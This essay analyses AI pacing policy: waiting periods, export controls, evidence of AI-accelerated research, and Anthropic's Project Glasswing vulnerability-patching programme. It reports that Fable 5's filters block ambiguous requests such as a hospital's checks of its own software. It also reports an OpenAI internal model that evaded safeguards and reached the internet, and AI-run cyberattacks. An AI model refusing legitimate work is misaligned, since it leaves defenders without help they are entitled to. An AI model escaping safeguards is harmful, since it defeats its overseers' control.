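Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Slowing down by the year or two he wants would therefore use up the whole lead, which is why both essays pair a slower frontier with export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backs three bills to tighten those controls.

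Tighter controls could make up for only part of an American slowdown. By the earlier timing formula, halving a Chinese developer's computing power delays its models by only a few months, and developers that copy American models would slow down a little more. These effects might let American developers delay by several months without losing their lead. A delay of one or two years would require China to slow down too, so the full plan depends on Amodei's third step, which he treats as the least certain.

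### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days and that a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei says he needs.

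Both totals are too high, as Häggström partly concedes by assuming that no progress happens during the wait. In practice, researchers can go on working with the previous model. Suppose that the new model would make research f times as fast as the old one does. A wait of W days then costs

*delay = W × (1 − 1/f)*

because the company later catches up on the missing work at the faster pace.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
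|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period slows progress little while each model is only a slightly better research assistant than the last, and slows it most when self-improvement is fastest. It also limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year, to 26 with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Because training a large model takes weeks or months, a company might never reach the limit of 26.

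### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, for less than four weeks in total. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after an internal model evaded safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Lotz (2026) recounts this episode in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

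Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety and security work, and the company says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. If the safety and security work continues, it may matter more than the delay.

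Governments have done less about speed. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported that by December six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year. These measures resemble Amodei's first step and do not require any company to delay training its next model.

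The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an intermediate measure, an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would target the frontier and need a reliable measure of intelligence, but existing measures become less reliable as models improve.

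### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has reasons both to boast about its progress and to conceal it. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate is very uncertain, since different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

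Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The acceleration also appears only when the data include unreleased models, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford observes in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

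Public models are improving quickly too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 3.6 months, compared with about four months on METR's earlier chart. A constant doubling time would mean steady exponential growth, while a feedback loop of self-improvement would keep shortening the doubling time. The change from four months to 3.6, measured on a partly new set of tasks, is too small to establish such a trend.

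Research also involves choosing which experiments to run, and results on how well AI does this conflict. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate coding program carry out the experiments it chose. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The results probably differ because Jaffe and Sherburn's problems had a measurable result to aim for, while METR's task required the model to decide what was worth measuring.

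Tasks that are hard to automate can also limit how much automating other tasks speeds up research. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues from this that a large increase in the code Anthropic writes need not mean an equal increase in research. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double their output, unless they found ways to substitute code for their other work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

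Google DeepMind's experience fitted the cautious view until recently. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rested on internal measurements, though the situation may have changed between the two.

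Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The evidence so far shows that AI has sped up research at one leading company, by an uncertain amount, but is much weaker on whether the speed-up will keep growing.

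### If gains compound, and if they don't

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes full automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion, which requires a feedback loop that gets faster even with a fixed number of chips. For that to happen, better models must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must raise total research effort, and the extra effort must produce better models faster than further improvements become harder to find.

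METR's findings made Davidson considerably more confident about the first link and slightly more confident about the third. The second link is doubtful because researchers need not only ideas but also chips for experiments, and more labour does not create more chips. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing rules out the strictest version of this objection. A shortage of chips could still appear later, when labour is far more plentiful than chips.

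In a hypothetical case, two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the first major improvement takes each of them six months. If progress is gradual, every later improvement also takes six months, but if it compounds, each takes 30 percent less time than the one before.

| Months since the leader started | Gradual: leader and follower | Compounding: leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
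| 6 | 1 and 0 improvements | 1 and 0 improvements |
| 12 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 18 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 2 |

For a year, counting improvements does not distinguish the two cases. Six months later, the compounding leader is four improvements ahead, although its lead in time is still six months. Real progress would run into physical limits, but the leader might gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of its system, before that happened.

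If gains compound in this way, who arrives first and when matter most, because the follower's copy comes too late to affect the outcome. A six-month pause by the leader alone would let the follower catch up just before the period of fastest progress. A joint pause would give both developers more time to prepare. If gains come gradually, rivals can respond to each improvement, and the number of chips a country can run and how widely its firms adopt AI matter more than who was first.

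Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the gains did not compound. At three times today's speed, a six-month lag would equal 18 months of progress at the present rate.

### When deployed chips do the research

Chip controls first limit deployment capacity, while limits on training first delay the date a new capability arrives. This distinction assumes that running a model is separate from improving one. Once copies of a model do AI research, running them also helps develop the next model, so chips that could have served customers can speed up its development instead.

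The leading developers have a large advantage in computing power. Wildeford roughly estimates that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much of it as ordinary users do. In Rhodium's scenarios, America has seven to 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, a sevenfold advantage would make research 2.6 times as fast and a twelvefold advantage 3.5 times as fast. Nobody knows the real relationship, and extra copies of a model will add much less if experiments or human judgement are the bottleneck.

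Several policies work differently under these conditions. An export control that halves a rival's chips also slows the work that leads to its next model, so the delay can grow over time instead of staying at a few months. A strong open-weight model gives every developer with enough chips the equivalent of a team of AI researchers, which could shorten the lag on the next capability as well as spread the present one. Amodei's waiting period restricts which jobs a model can do inside the company that built it, without changing the trained weights.

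Delaying the frontier and slowing AI's spread can merge into one policy for states and large companies, but they remain different policies with different effects for a criminal group with one rented server. Such a group cannot run enough research to reach the frontier, whatever model it has downloaded, but it can still use that model for an attack.

If American companies have most of the world's AI computing and each advance speeds up the next, the first system that its makers cannot control will probably appear in America. Preventing that would require limiting how much computing American developers use for automated research. Export controls could make such limits easier to accept by protecting America's lead, but they could equally persuade developers that they are in a race and need to finish it.

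### Rivals, regulators and hidden models

The objection that rivals will catch up is strongest among American companies, where one delayed training run can erase a lead of a few months. A law binding all of them would answer the objection within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers, so the harm from a long delay depends on what a lead is worth. A lead is valuable if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control the system, coming first does not prevent a disaster. A state that pauses still has to worry about a less careful developer behind it, which is the best argument for using a short lead to seek a joint agreement while the lead lasts.

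A second doubt concerns who would do the slowing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Later events partly support Karpf, since Anthropic chose its own 14 days and decided which of METR's evidence the public could read. But METR was free to disclose that the cuts mattered, and Amodei's second principle would give outside testers the power to stop a training run. Karpf's objection is therefore an argument for putting the rules into law, and it doesn't weaken the case for slowing down.

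Slower release can also make the frontier harder to see. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If a company keeps training while it withholds its models, outsiders will judge the frontier by older ones, and defenders will lose warning time. The company could also use the unreleased models for research during the pause. Anthropic's delay to pretraining limits the problem for now because it slows the internal frontier as well. Risk assessments at the start of internal use would help more, if someone outside the company reads them.

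Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise a different challenge in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. On this view, delaying frontier development by a few months changes little, because hospitals, courts and factories will take years to integrate the models they already have.

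That argument is persuasive for the economy, where most of the benefits and many of the harms depend on adoption. It is less persuasive for the July incidents, which did not require any customer to adopt anything. An AI company is also best placed to adopt its own models quickly, since it has the chips and engineers and does not need to convince an outside buyer. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they point to a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, human judgement will keep limiting how fast the leading developers can move.

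## Misuse, and what defenders did with the time

The July incidents needed only one developer and its own models. Deliberate misuse is different, because each additional person who can use a dangerous model is another possible attacker. Suppose N people can use a model, a share p of them would attempt a catastrophic attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. Then, roughly,

*chance of at least one success = 1 − e^(−N × p × s)*

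The table uses invented figures, with one would-be attacker per million users.

| Users | Expected attempts | Chance of a catastrophe if 1 attempt in 20 succeeds | Chance if 1 attempt in 200 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 10 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99% | 39% |

Limits on access reduce N, checks on users reduce p, and defences reduce s. In this model, defences that make success ten times rarer cancel a tenfold increase in users. But real attackers differ widely in skill, so if the first thousand users include a state's hackers, they could matter more than the next ten million.

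### The record of attacks

So far the best-known AI-run attacks have come from a few capable actors. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, gives three examples. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July 2026. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

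Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its hosted model, Claude. If they had run a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had records of their prompts. Developers' threat reports therefore contain much more information about hosted models than about open ones, and the small number of reported attacks with open models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

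None of the three cases shows that harm grows with the number of users. A state can usually find a substitute for a model it cannot get, and the July attack had no human attacker. A rise in attacks after a strong model became free to download would be better evidence.

Something like that may have begun in October, three months after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. People in the industry called the month "Black October" after many critical software flaws were announced, including some in GitLab, a service that stores companies' code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites press reports that emergency response teams were under strain and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. But an announced flaw isn't an attack, and defenders with AI also find more flaws. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency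 firms have always suffered large thefts, so such thefts are a poor measure of new harm.

### What a novice still lacks

For biological weapons, the main worry is that a model could replace an expert's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether language models help novices do complex work in a real laboratory. The preregistered main outcome was finishing a sequence of three tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from its genetic code.

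Access to language models did not raise the completion rate, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that skills such as sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. They also warn that a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

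*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests novices only on work at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. The study measures how well people perform with a model's help, which is more relevant to misuse than the model's own exam score. But even a perfect result would not show whether the same people could do lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

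An attacker with good advice still needs materials, equipment, practice and the wish to kill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the intent to kill, yet the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody. The laboratory trial is some evidence that practical skill was still an obstacle in mid-2025. We can infer less from it about the much stronger models of late 2026, particularly any that can watch a user work and correct mistakes.

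Hacking has fewer such obstacles. An attack needs a flaw and an exploit, as Epoch AI points out, and a model like Mythos Preview can supply both. The model can also do the hands-on work, since it happens on a computer. The attacker still needs a motive, enough computing capacity, a way into the target and probably good software to direct the model. Booz Allen Hamilton argues that testing the model alone understates the danger, because much of an attacker's ability comes from the tools and instructions used with it.

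### The head start for selected defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Mythos Preview before anyone else, grew in stages.

| Date in 2026 | New access for defenders | What other people could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for about 50 partners | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with safeguards, within weeks |
| 2 June | Programme opens to about 150 more organisations | GPT-5.5, with safeguards |
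| 9 June | Mythos 5 for a small group of partners | Fable 5, with strong filters against hacking |
| 21 August | Results of Mythos 5's code scans for business customers | Kimi K3's open weights, since late July |
| 4 November | No change | Kimi K3.1 Pro's open weights |

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water and health services, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a serious attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. The export order of 12 June then interrupted use of Mythos 5, and at the end of the month many partners, including those abroad, were still waiting to regain access.

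Fable 5 gave everyone else less help. Anthropic had set its filters to block ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones, and it counts searching for software flaws as ambiguous because both attackers and defenders do it. A hospital technician who asked Fable 5 to check the hospital's own software for flaws could therefore expect an answer from a weaker model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, though they got only its findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

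The head start varied by group. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, comes closest to a free and unrestricted equivalent. The original partners had seven months before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release its weights, the June group had at most five, the August customers had two and a half, and any group that never qualified had none. The head start could be somewhat longer, since a match on simulated networks doesn't establish that K3.1 Pro finds new flaws as well as Mythos 5 does. AISI adds that neither model completed its hardest network.

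About 200 organisations is a small share of those that need help. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, so each repair protects far more people than the partner's own staff. But a small water company benefits from a fix only when somebody there installs it.

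### How many flaws people fixed

Partners that repaired their own software moved fast. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool built on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

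Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview, find. The totals on 2 November were as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
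| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without a check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had not reported another 4,100 or so that had passed the outside check, partly because it lacked the capacity. Some of those need no report, because someone else had already found them or the maintainer would not consider them worth fixing. Even so, part of the delay in patching arose before the volunteer maintainers had been told about the flaws.

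These totals date from two days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, when outsiders could expect a free model close to the June frontier. Most of the open-source repairs that Anthropic had asked for were still unfinished then. But many of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have dealt with the worst flaws first.

According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that have been patched, so it doesn't show how long the others will wait. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. At their average pace since April, about three patches a day, they would need four years to clear the November backlog. This projection is crude, since patches follow reports with a delay and the pace may rise.

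The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, only 15 more than in September, although the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck also says that Anthropic updates this ledger infrequently, in batches, which may explain part of the difference from the 629 fixes in the totals. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sets of figures and concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and some reads more into Anthropic's numbers than they support.

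VulnCheck's criticism of report quality is stronger. Anthropic says 94 percent of the findings that outside firms checked were real, but most of its reports to maintainers skipped that check. Maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of other products, had published 34 such reports. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, accepted six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Reviewing false reports leaves volunteers less time for real ones.

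Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic, one of them in Ghost, a program for running newsletters and websites. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful effort to find and fix flaws would also produce a low number, because researchers usually give the maintainer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The count doesn't show how many attacks the patches prevented.

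Data on the most important outcomes is missing. Anthropic's totals do not include how many users installed the patches. Cornelißen notes that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. The partners with the most staff and money probably made the best use of the time, but this lack of visibility makes them the hardest to assess.

### Fast patches and slow migrations

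By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If the patch arrives just before the 90-day deadline, users may therefore have four and a half months between discovery and publication. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this schedule is becoming unsafe because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw, such as a code change, into a working exploit before the official announcement. Defenders then have to install patches sooner, with less time to test them.

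Fast updates can cause damage too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software detect new kinds of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had sent it to everyone at once, and afterwards began releasing such updates in stages. Staged releases lower the risk of a mass failure but leave the last customers unprotected for longer.

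Replacing the world's encryption takes far longer. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most common methods of exchanging secret keys. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. In 2022 the US government set a goal of moving most of its systems to new encryption by 2035. Every browser, bank card and industrial controller that uses the old methods needs new software or hardware. An enemy who copies encrypted messages today can read them once a suitable computer exists.

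AI has now given more reason to worry about that timetable. On 30 November Anthropic published results from an internal model, including a new quantum attack on some problems related to the replacement methods. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. After three decades of warning, the work was still unfinished, largely because the danger had always seemed distant.

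### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Finding and patching flaws is only one way for society to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a series of steps leading to harm, in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Policies that slow the frontier or its spread act on the first two steps. *Adaptation* means reducing the expected damage while taking development and spread as given.

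Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by the link it acts on. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by restricting other things the attacker needs or by threatening punishment. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can hide its staff's addresses (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), and plant false documents so a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy).

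The table gives some of their examples for attacks on infrastructure and applies the same scheme to an engineered pathogen.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on prosecution, better detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials |
| Defence | AI-aided security, shared warnings | Protective equipment, cleaner indoor air |
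| Remedy | Spare capacity, plans for rapid repair, compensation | Vaccines, treatment, isolation of the sick |

Project Glasswing was almost entirely defence. Spare pumps and manual controls at a waterworks are a remedy, and they help no matter which flaw an attacker uses, including one that defenders haven't found. The operator can install them without access to a frontier model. A programme that measures its progress in patches could neglect remedies like these, even though they don't add to the maintainers' queue.

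Bernardi and colleagues expected controls on a fixed level of ability to become impractical sooner than controls on the leading systems, and Toner expected the same a year later. Bernardi and colleagues recommended adaptation as a complement to controls and did not claim that their examples would work well enough to replace controls.

### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary limits on what companies may sell. They argue that a measure is more extraordinary, and that a government should have to give a stronger justification for it, if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

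They mainly argue that such controls gain too little time. Open-weight models follow the frontier within months, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to restrict those models, then online access to other capable models, and perhaps research itself. A defence that depends on a single chokepoint could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. They would rather spend the money on bug bounties, security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and tighter control of the materials for biological weapons.

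Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because an attacker still has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an exploit, and Mythos Preview can do that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier changes were painful and that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved.

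A second difficulty is political. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming, which they attribute to accumulated vetoes and procedures. They see this as a reason to improve government, but it also means that a country may not have built the resilience it could have by the time a model makes it necessary. Limiting a few companies is easier to arrange, which is part of its appeal.

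Pathogens raise the strongest objection. The first covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, the fastest development ever, and supplying the world took much longer. No lag measured in 2026 between a frontier model and an open one is long enough to cover that whole process. Vaccines against whole virus families could be ready beforehand, but most do not exist yet. Better bug bounties will not help if the ability to make biological weapons reaches the public before defences do.

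The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Kapoor and Narayanan do not rely on vaccines. Screening DNA orders and tracking materials are avoidance measures, and a government could require much of the screening within months. These measures also control a chokepoint, but they restrict laboratory supplies instead of models. They work only as long as materials and practical skill remain scarce, and the laboratory trial gives modest evidence that skill is still scarce. Someone who doubts that this will last has good reason to want limits on biological abilities in open models as well, since the two kinds of control fail for different reasons.

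Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can help, and say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a few months help, which depends on the repair defenders have to make.

| Defence | Time it takes | Compared with a lag of four to eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | About two weeks, for those finished | Much shorter |
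| Normal schedule for publishing a flaw | Up to four and a half months | About the same as the shortest lags |
| Developing a vaccine after an outbreak | 11 months at record speed, then manufacture | Longer |
| Clearing the November backlog of open-source flaws | About four years at the average pace | Much longer |
| Replacing vulnerable encryption | 19 years, from NIST's request in 2016 to the goal of 2035 | Many times longer |

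Only the first two fit within the lag. The backlog could fit too, because funding can add people to check reports and write patches. Without more maintainers, extra months would mostly let the queue grow. The August customers had two and a half months between the first scans and the release of K3.1 Pro's open weights. Another six months of lag would have more than tripled their time to act on what the scans found, but six months would cover only about a fortieth of the work of replacing the world's encryption.
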